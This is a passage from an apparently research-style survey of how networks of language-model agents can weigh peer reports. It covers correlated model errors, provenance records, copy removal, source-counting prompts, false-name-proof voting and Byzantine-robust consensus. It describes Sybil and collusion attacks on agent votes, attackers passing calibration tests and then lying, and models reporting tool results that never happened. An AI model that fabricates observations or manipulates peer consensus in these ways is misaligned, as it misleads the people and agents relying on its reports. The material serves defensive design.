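Here ρ is the correlation between any two reports' errors, and k cannot exceed 1/ρ. If the memo accounts for half of each report's error variance, ten reports count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a million count as no more than two.

| Correlation between errors | 5 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
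| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for groups of similar respondents. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the limits on what dependent sources can provide tend to be remarkably low. The formula is exact in Bara's model, where errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated, but it is only a rough approximation for yes-or-no votes.

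Agents that run the same model may also misread the memo in the same way. If their own errors have correlation γ, the error variance of their average cannot fall below σ² + γν², however many agents read the memo.

### Bara's experiments

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to combine them into a total. The memo's figures also differed somewhat from the company's true revenue.

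Two formulas then each combined the model's estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. One formula treated all reports as independent, and the other allowed for shared memos. Bara tuned both on 100 fictional companies and tested them on 300 others.

| Reports | Intervals containing the truth, assuming independence | Intervals containing the truth, allowing for shared memos |
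|---|---|---|
| 1 report from 1 memo | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 16 reports from 1 memo | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 32 reports from 1 memo | 26.3% | at least 85% |
| 16 reports from 16 memos | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The last row shows that a large number of reports does no harm by itself. With 16 separate memos, the assumption of independence was correct and the two formulas performed equally well.

Even the second formula was somewhat overconfident, because it assumed that the model's errors were independent across readings of the same memo, when their correlation was 0.719. Under that assumption, going from one reading to 32 should have cut the error variance by about 65%, but it fell by only 18%. Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with 2.8 if the reading errors had been independent. A formula that allowed for the correlation kept the share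 of correct intervals between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara chose to test this formula after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from the separate set of 100 companies.

The experiments used one small model and one kind of synthetic document, with no attacker. They combined the reports using only formulas, so the results do not show how a language model would judge the same 32 reports by reading them.

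### Can wording reveal a copy?

Bara also tested a program designed to recognise copies by their wording. It converted each report's explanation into numbers representing its meaning, and grouped reports with similar numbers. For each of 200 fictional companies, Bara produced four reports from either one memo or four. Bara then replaced the explanations with standard texts that used either similar or different vocabulary, but left the revenue estimates unchanged.

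Changing the vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero. At the threshold Bara chose in advance, the program wrongly merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and wrongly separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. No other threshold brought both error rates below 85%.

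This was a deliberately hard test. The standard texts contained no trace of the memo behind them, so a detector trained on reworded news copies, or an agent told to count each source once, would have had no additional evidence to use. Real copies often keep an unusual phrase or a detail that reveals their source. The experiment shows that rewording can defeat this kind of check, but not how often it does in practice.

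A network can also limit the influence of similar messages without deciding which ones are copies. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a way to do this for news feeds. In its simplest form, the method links posts that are closer in meaning than a chosen distance, and groups posts that have exactly the same links. Each group gets the same total weight, which is split among its members. The method then averages the weights over many distances, so the result doesn't depend on any single one.

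An attacker who adds 90 near-identical posts to ten unrelated ones gets 90% of a feed that treats all posts equally. Under this method the share is about 9%, and another thousand near-copies would barely change it. Berriaud and colleagues prove that the limit does not depend on the number of copies, but an attacker can get around it by writing dissimilar posts.

The method works better for a feed, where readers benefit from variety, than for counting evidence. If seven honest peers each find that a package steals passwords, they will probably write much the same thing, and the method would then give their seven independent reports the combined weight of one.

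Shared mistakes can be a better clue to copying than shared wording. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) presents a method for databases that copy from one another. Two accurate databases will agree on many correct entries even if neither copied the other, but they are unlikely to contain the same errors unless one did. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and every entry has five equally likely wrong values. Two independent databases would then share a wrong value in 0.8% of entries. If one copied 80% of its entries from the other, they would share a wrong value in about 16%, which is 20 times as many. The same copying would make a shared correct value only 1.2 times as likely.

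To use this method, an agent needs many past answers from the same peers and a fairly good idea of which were wrong. Dong and colleagues also assume that independent sources seldom make the same mistake, but language models often make the same mistakes.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs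 were different.

In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A method that looks for shared mistakes would almost certainly treat one as a copy of the other.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar correlations for rough numerical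 estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images.

| Reports combined | Correlation between errors | Independent reports they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges: five open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 judges: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
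| 30 estimates from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 17 image models from eight families (*Hidden Clones*) | not given | 2.5 to 3.6 |

Choosing models from different companies does not reliably make their errors less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Comparing what models write is also an unreliable test of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found, across 38 models, that measuring similarity in meaning missed differences that helped predict which models would fail together.

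Mixing strong and weak models made the judges more independent. Eleven judges of both kinds were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But their majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other.

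Some reported correlations overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But when an event surprises everyone, every forecast is wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters who reasoned independently would have correlated errors.

Agreement between models can still be good evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four developers solve problems separately, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer to those problems, but it did on 3% of graduate science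 questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test. Two unrelated mistakes rarely match on the mathematics problems, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but they always match on a yes-or-no question such as "Is this package safe?", which has only one wrong answer.

### Honest agents that act like fakes

Suppose the package is malware and six of the ten honest peers run a model that misclassifies it as safe. "Safe" then wins six to four, even if the other four peers answer correctly.

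Together, the six honest answers amount to about one real check of the package, so they are worth slightly more than six fakes. But the agent makes the same mistake if it counts either group as six independent checks.

Unanimous answers can still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked one model each medical question eight times. On a standard set of exam questions, the eight answers were identical for 746 questions and wrong for 100 of those (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

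Wang and colleagues then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Depending on the dataset, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Challenging a consensus can therefore provide information that the original answers do not, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

Adding honest agents helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no judgements from 28 models and estimated the correlation in the tendencies behind them. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and the average was about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. By their formula, if each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation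 is 0.6, even an unlimited number of honest agents would produce a wrong majority about 25% of the time, compared with 5% for ten independent agents.

Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, all running the same model, on questions requiring rough estimates. Averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model's answers shared.

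A network can measure some of this dependence by giving its agents questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend this check but found that the measured correlation can be misleading. When they built test cases in which a small group of judges failed together, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The ten judges then seemed worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, although their majority vote had become less reliable. An attacker could create the same false impression by having its identities disagree on the test questions and agree only on the question it wants to win.

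## Does telling an agent where reports come from help?

To tell copied reports from independent ones, an agent needs information beyond the reports themselves. The most direct kind is provenance, a record of where a report came from and what earlier material it derives from. If five peers call a software package unsafe and all five records lead back to one security bulletin, the agent knows that the peers relied on the same document instead of each checking the package.

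### What a provenance record contains

In *MemLineage* (2026), a design that protects agents' stored memories, each entry contains:

- its text and a unique identifier
- the writer, which may be a user, an agent, a tool or an outside party
- a hash of the original data, which works as a short fingerprint, and another of the prompt at the time of writing
- the "parent" entries it derives from, each with a weight for its contribution
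- a trust level, the time and a one-time random number
- a digital signature over all the other fields

Software can follow the parents back until it reaches entries that have none, which are the evidence roots. The signature stops anyone without the key from removing a parent or changing a date. The design specifies the exact bytes of each entry, because a looser format would let an attacker create two different entries with the same valid signature.

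However, a signature protects the writer's record even when that record is incomplete. An agent that copied the bulletin can leave it out of the list of parents, and its report then looks like an original observation. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, addresses the same problem, that the agent signing a message is the one whose claims are in doubt. Even an honest agent's record may be wrong, because language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. Under the protocol, a party other than the agent logs events such as tool results, and each message includes the log entries that support its claims. An agent that says it scanned the package would have to attach the entry for the scan. This makes invented observations harder to pass off as real, provided the recipient trusts whoever keeps the log.

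A complete and accurate record can still miss a common cause. Five agents may each scan the package and attach a genuine log entry, while all five scanners use the same outdated list of known malware. The records would show five separate roots, but one gap in the list could make all five reports wrong. Records can therefore show that reports with a shared root depend on one another, but not that reports with separate roots are independent.

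The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely link them to individual claims or track them from one agent to another. None of the system descriptions it reviewed established that tampering with the records would be detectable.

### How models respond to copied news

Even an accurate record of where reports come from helps only if the agent uses it properly. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports, which newspapers often copy from one another. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, their software matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many of the matching articles were not in the sample. Of 150 matches they examined, 52 were stories from the same news agency and 40 were shared between papers with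 the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

The researchers then asked four language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. The models could not know the answers, and without any report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets.

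| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
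| Three identical reports and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three differently worded reports and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies of the same report. Forcing a choice between true and false did not cause this effect. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies, and it accepted the other 96%.

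Different outlet names mattered as much as repetition. Llama accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. This is worrying because Sybil identities add new names to a network. But more copies did not always increase acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten copies. Prompt length did not explain phi4's fall, although some of its answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections.

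The note about a single source had no significant effect on either small model, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim. This was an overreaction, because three copies of a story are worth about as much as one, and Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report (first row). With the note, Pro also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treated the note as a warning and did not use it to count sources.

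A note falsely saying that three copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. But Pro's acceptance of differently worded reports fell from 100% to 36% when a note called them rewrites, and a false note would presumably have had the same effect. A participant who can insert such a note could therefore use it to discredit independent reports. The models tested are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger models.

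### Claims about origin that nobody has checked

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the message itself. Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the slot for tool results. Authenticated provenance is an origin established outside the text.

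Their experiments show that models give weight to the first two without the third. In one set, nine models worked on arithmetic problems after seeing a wrong answer. All nine adopted it more often when it appeared as a tool's output than when a user stated it. When it came from a user, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" by a median of about 18 percentage points, even though there was no calculator. The name of the tool made little difference.

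Kawada and Kellis also show that reading more carefully cannot fix this. If two parties can produce the same text, a model that sees only the text cannot tell which of them wrote it, and any extra trust it gives one also goes to the other. Software has to check the origin outside the conversation, as it does with signed answers.

In the same study, models largely discounted an exact repeat of an earlier tool message, which seems to conflict with phi4's reaction to copied news. Source names may explain the difference, since each copied news report carried a different outlet's name, while the repeated tool message came with no new source.

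### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores a note about copies, software can remove the copies instead. Metales and colleagues tested this on a simulated stream of news, in which one model judged each claim before another model learned it. The software grouped reports it identified as copies into chains and showed the judging model only the earliest report from each chain.

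In the most realistic version, the researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles. They spread most false claims through chains of copies, and some through two sources that did not copy each other. The table compares acceptance of the claims when all reports were included with acceptance when only one report per chain was included.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
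|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in verbatim or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in copies rewritten by a model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewritten copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had originally found those chains with the same software. The rewritten copies don't have this problem. Llama's acceptance of true claims fell by ten percentage points because repetition had been persuading it to accept true claims as well as false ones. The researchers tested the two Gemini models only in an earlier simulation, where the method reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 points for Flash and 16 for Pro. Flash already accepted most single reports, so removing copies could not help it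 much.

Ordinary text comparison recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. The researchers therefore added a test that treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers, dates and quotations are new. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Adding invented details reduced the share caught to 74%. The test recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add facts of their own.

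A few missed copies can undo much of the benefit, because each one looks like a new source. If software recognises 92% of copies and makes its mistakes independently, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so a rule that accepts any claim with two separate chains would accept more than half of the copied lies. In the test on real articles, that rule accepted 45% of lies in rewrites with invented details and 99% of lies from colluding sources. It also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

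Metales and colleagues say that collusion remains an open problem. Colluding sources do not copy each other, so there are no copied reports to remove. A Sybil attacker can also avoid copying by giving each identity its own story. The researchers suggest looking at ownership, publication times and agency credits, as journalists do. In an agent network, credentials that trace each report to a principal would serve a similar purpose, but they would not reveal collusion between separate principals.

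### Why counting each source once can make answers worse

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested such an instruction on 2,976 small artificial problems ("worlds"). Each world has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each produce three reports. Any single report is right 65% of the time.

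The researchers varied the dependence δ, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. When δ is 1, a source's three reports always agree, so the second and third add no information. When δ is 0, the reports share a source label but make independent mistakes, like three instruments owned by one weather company. The prompt included δ, the error rates, the prior probability and which reports shared a source, so a short program could calculate the exact probability of "yes" in every world. The researchers scored each model by its mismatch, the average squared difference between its probability and the exact one.

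The instruction told models to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. With δ at 0, the two strongest of the four models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed it to within 0.001 in all 744 worlds. This raised their mismatch by 0.044. It had been almost zero without the instruction because both models already weighed the reports correctly.

When δ is 0, three agreeing reports from one source should count as three, but the instruction counts them as one. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first and all six reports are "yes". Each report multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so six reports raise the odds to about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. Counting each source once leaves two reports, which raise the odds to only about 3.4 to 1, or 77.5%.

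Using only a source's earliest report adds a second loss when its reports disagree. If the first report is "no" and the next two are "yes", an agent following the instruction counts the source as a "no". Using the majority of the source's reports would avoid this. The table shows the mismatch for a program that follows each rule exactly.

| Dependence δ | Worth of a source whose three reports agree | Earliest report only | Each source's majority | Every report as independent |
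|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 reports | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1 report | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

When reports depend only mildly on one another, treating them all as independent does less harm than keeping only the earliest. Keeping only the earliest protects against exact copying, but it does the most harm when there is no copying.

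The weaker models responded differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The instruction raised its mismatch by 0.030 when δ was 0 and lowered it by 0.030 when δ was 1. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the prior probability. When δ was 0, it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 worlds, and in 164 of those the answer happened to equal the prior. The instruction still lowered its mismatch from 0.079 to 0.065, so whether a model follows the instruction is a poor guide to whether the instruction helps.

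A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. It carried almost no risk, since it did not increase any of the four models' mismatch by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. But it also helped less where help was needed. When δ was 1, it reduced Haiku's mismatch by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the stricter instruction.

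Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model on questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and repeating the test when the prompt changes. Their full set of tests cost between $0.43 and $80.06 per model. The strong results of Opus and Sol also relied on exact figures that a real network would seldom have. When a follow-up described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of worlds and Sol in 44%, whereas both had matched it in all of the same worlds when given the figures. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the models no longer had all the information used to calculate that answer.

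### When the discounted group is right

Discounting can also silence the best-informed agents. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied 13 agents built on five base models. Agents with the same base model shared about one vote. This raised accuracy on 160 questions from a broad multiple-choice test to 71.6%, from 62.4% under a simple majority.

The mix of agents happened to suit the method. Six ran Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time, while four ran Qwen2.5 and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Discounting stopped the six Llama agents from outvoting the four more accurate Qwen agents.

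Berti-Equille then repeated the test with hundreds of smaller selections of agents. Discounting beat a simple majority in 98% of randomly chosen selections where the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of ten percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting did worse than a simple majority in 84% of selections, with a median loss of three points. In another test, adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the original 13 raised the simple majority's accuracy from 61.2% to 80.8%, while accuracy with discounting stayed at 71% to 72%.

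The same method protected well against a group that always lied. Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each school science question. Once they formed a majority, the accuracy of simple voting collapsed. If the liars' records showed that they shared a base model, discounting kept accuracy at about 86% however many there were. If they hid this, a version that grouped agents by how often they agreed still achieved about 72%.

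So it matters whether the agents that agree are usually right, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell without known answers. Two candidate measures did little better than chance when combined across four tests. With only 20 known answers, choosing the single most accurate agent gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for discounting. But an attacker could answer those 20 questions honestly and lie later, which is a weakness of any accuracy record.

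### Who should do the discounting?

Software should do most of the work of tracing and weighing reports. A program can check signatures, follow records back to their roots and apply the same arithmetic every time, regardless of any claims a message contains about itself. Models are less dependable, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed solutions to logic puzzles. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check them, but adopted every one when it was shown them while solving the puzzle. A model might similarly recognise that five reports share a source and still be persuaded by all five. Opus and Sol did weigh dependent reports correctly, but only when given figures that a short program could have used to do the same.

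*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes such a division. A model reads one source at a time and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, its reasons and the source's provenance. The reliability category depends on features that software can observe, such as the source's length, because models' own statements of confidence are unreliable. A fixed rule then combines the results. It gives smaller weights to reports with a shared origin, so that together they count only as the effective number of independent reports described in the previous section.

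Wu's rule also counts the sources that the system consulted but that did not support the claim. Suppose a claim initially has a 20% chance of being true, and each source supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two of three sources support the claim, the probability that it is true is about 39%. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.1%, even though the number of supporters is the same.

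Wu has not tested the proposed weights for shared origins, and the system Wu measured used weights set by hand. That system also showed summaries of earlier sources to the model. A network that expects fake identities should leave those summaries out, so that the model cannot conform to them. Reading reports separately prevents the model from comparing them and noticing, for instance, that two contain the same odd mistake. A second pass could look for such signs after the software has stored the first judgements.

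The software still needs a figure for the correlation, which is often unknown. If five peers call the package safe and their records don't show where their answers came from, the right confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 98.6%, as in the previous section's example. Metales and colleagues recommend letting models wait when they lack enough independent evidence. An agent that needs 95% confidence before installing software should therefore wait and look for a check with a separate, verified origin instead of asking more peers.

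## Which group decision rules still work when some fake agents get in?

Even if a network charges for identities, checks credentials and discounts copies, some fake identities will probably still take part in its decisions. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. A Byzantine agent is therefore one that may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things.

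Lamport and colleagues proved that loyal generals are guaranteed to agree only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. In the software package example, ten honest peers can tolerate four fakes, because 10 out of 14 is 71%. A fifth fake lowers the honest share to exactly two-thirds, which is not enough.

### Agreement is not truth

In the formal problem, one general, the commander, sends an order to the others. *The Generals*, a blog post on distributed systems, gives the two conditions a solution must meet. All loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's.

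Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders general A to attack, but general B tells A that the order was to retreat. If B is lying, the commander is loyal, so A must attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, A sees the same messages and still attacks. By the same reasoning, B follows the order to retreat, so the two loyal generals do different things.

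Digital signatures remove the one-third limit, because two contradictory orders signed by the commander prove that the commander is a traitor. According to notes on the paper, also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, only two generals then need to be loyal.

To hold a vote, each agent can act as commander once and send its answer as the order. Every honest agent then has the same list of answers, and if they all apply the same rule to it, they reach the same verdict. But the verdict can be wrong. With four fakes, "safe" still wins outright 35% of the time, and all the honest agents then install the malware even though the protocol worked correctly.

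Language model agents often disagree honestly, so a few fakes can tip a close vote. This is less of a problem for the machines that engineers usually protect with voting. Honest copies of one program give the same answer to the same input, so ten of them always outvote four fakes.

The theorem also takes the list of generals as given. If registration is free, an attacker can keep adding fakes until they exceed the protocol's limit, and the protocol cannot measure what share of its members are fake. Byzantine fault tolerance therefore needs one of the earlier defences, such as a charge on identities or a credential for each principal, to keep the number of fakes below that limit.

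### Votes that extra names cannot sway

Under some voting rules, nobody gains by adding identities, even if anyone can create them freely. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the rules of this kind that treat the options alike and never make a voter worse off for voting. With two options, the best of these rules picks the option that everyone votes for, if there is one, and otherwise decides by coin toss. The others sometimes ignore the votes and choose at random.

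Suppose there are two options, "safe" and "unsafe", and each has at least one vote. If another vote for "safe" reduced its chance of winning, its supporters would do better to stay away. If it increased that chance, somebody who had already voted "safe" would gain by voting again. A rule that prevents both must therefore ignore any votes after the first for each option. The options must have equal chances at one vote each, so they also have equal chances at 100 to 1. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) uses this example to show how little such a rule responds to voters.

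A cost per identity allows a much better rule. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, each voter casts one vote for free and pays c for every further vote, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to them. If both options have votes, the leading one should win with probability

1/2 + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote then improves the attacker's chances by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If the attack is worth $1,000 and an extra identity costs $150, c is 0.15. A lead of one vote wins 65% of the time, a lead of two 80%, a lead of three 95%, and a lead of four always. The rule works even if the attacker sees every other vote first. Under a simple majority, only a fee of more than $1,000 would deter an attacker who could wait for an even split. Close votes are rare in large groups, so the rule almost always picks the option that most voters prefer. Wagman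 and Conitzer (2014) later extended the approach to arbitrary costs.

The rule needs a good estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. If the attack is worth $10,000, a price of $150 makes c 0.015, and an option needs a lead of 34 to be certain of winning. Colluders can also profit by sharing the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. If both supporters of one option buy an extra vote, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 and gains 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such deals, but with c at 0.1 and support for each option between one-third and two-thirds, it goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

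A group can avoid choosing at random if it favours one option. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that non-random rules with both properties cannot treat all options alike. One such rule is to install a package only if every peer calls it safe. No number of fake "safe" votes can override one honest "unsafe", but a single mistake or saboteur can block a safe package. Requiring only two-thirds of the votes is a compromise, but it lets an attacker benefit from extra identities again.

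The table compares five rules in the package example, with ten honest peers who are each right 70% of the time. The fakes always vote for the wrong answer.

| Rule | Malware rejected, no fakes | Malware rejected, five fakes | Safe package installed, no fakes | Safe package installed, five fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with a coin toss for ties | 90% | 38% | 90% | 38% |
| Unanimity, otherwise a coin toss | 51% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
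| Wagman and Conitzer's rule, c = 0.15 | 87% | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| Install if two-thirds say "safe" | 99% | 85% | 65% | 3% |
| Install if all say "safe" | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3% | 0% |

The third rule does almost as badly as a majority vote once five fakes have joined. But an attacker has no financial reason to pay for more than one fake, and with a single fake the rule rejects malware about 80% of the time.

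### Filtering answers by their quality

Agents can also read one another's work instead of just counting votes. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describe a method called Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours in the network and scores theirs too. It ignores any confidence that the senders claim.
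3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the worst. F is the largest number of bad neighbours that the designers expect any agent to have.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the remaining ones, and the agents repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds.

The network also needs enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Otherwise, discarding answers could split the network into parts that settle on different conclusions.

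Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports. Seven agents worked on mathematics problems for six rounds. Three tests had one attacker each, and the HMMT test had three attackers against four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol. The ranges cover different network shapes.

| Problems | Honest majority right, Self-Anchored Consensus | Honest majority right, reported confidence |
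|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| MATH-500 | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| AIME 2025 | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | 93% | 10% |

Three attackers among seven exceeds the classical limit of one third. The method can tolerate this because an honest agent only has to recognise a good answer, not establish how many peers support it. Its guarantee is also weaker. The answers an agent keeps will score at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but the agent assigns those scores itself, so an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and stay wrong.

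The comparison favors the new method. The attackers always claimed a confidence of 1.0, which is hard on the older method. They also replayed stored answers from a weak model and never argued or adapted an answer to look convincing, which made them easier for the new method to handle. In the HMMT test, the honest agents had solved every problem before any discussion, so they would have done better to ignore their peers. Discussion did help in the MATH-500 test, where the weaker honest agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60% and the stronger ones from 68% to 71–72%. The new method needs 91 model calls per question for seven agents and six rounds.

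*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) separates the agents that answer from those that evaluate. It combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of evaluators cannot move this point very far. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest, so an attacker with free identities can defeat it by registering enough fake evaluators.

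### One agent that never changes its mind

Persistent argument is a harder test than stored answers. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed it with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. If b(t) is an agent's belief in round t and s is its initial opinion, its next belief is

b(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ)[αb(t) + (1 − α) × (weighted average of its peers' beliefs)].

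Here γ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its initial opinion, and α measures how slowly it moves away from its current one. If γ is zero for all the honest agents and one attacker never changes its opinion, every honest agent connected to the attacker eventually adopts that opinion, though more slowly if the attacker's weight is small.

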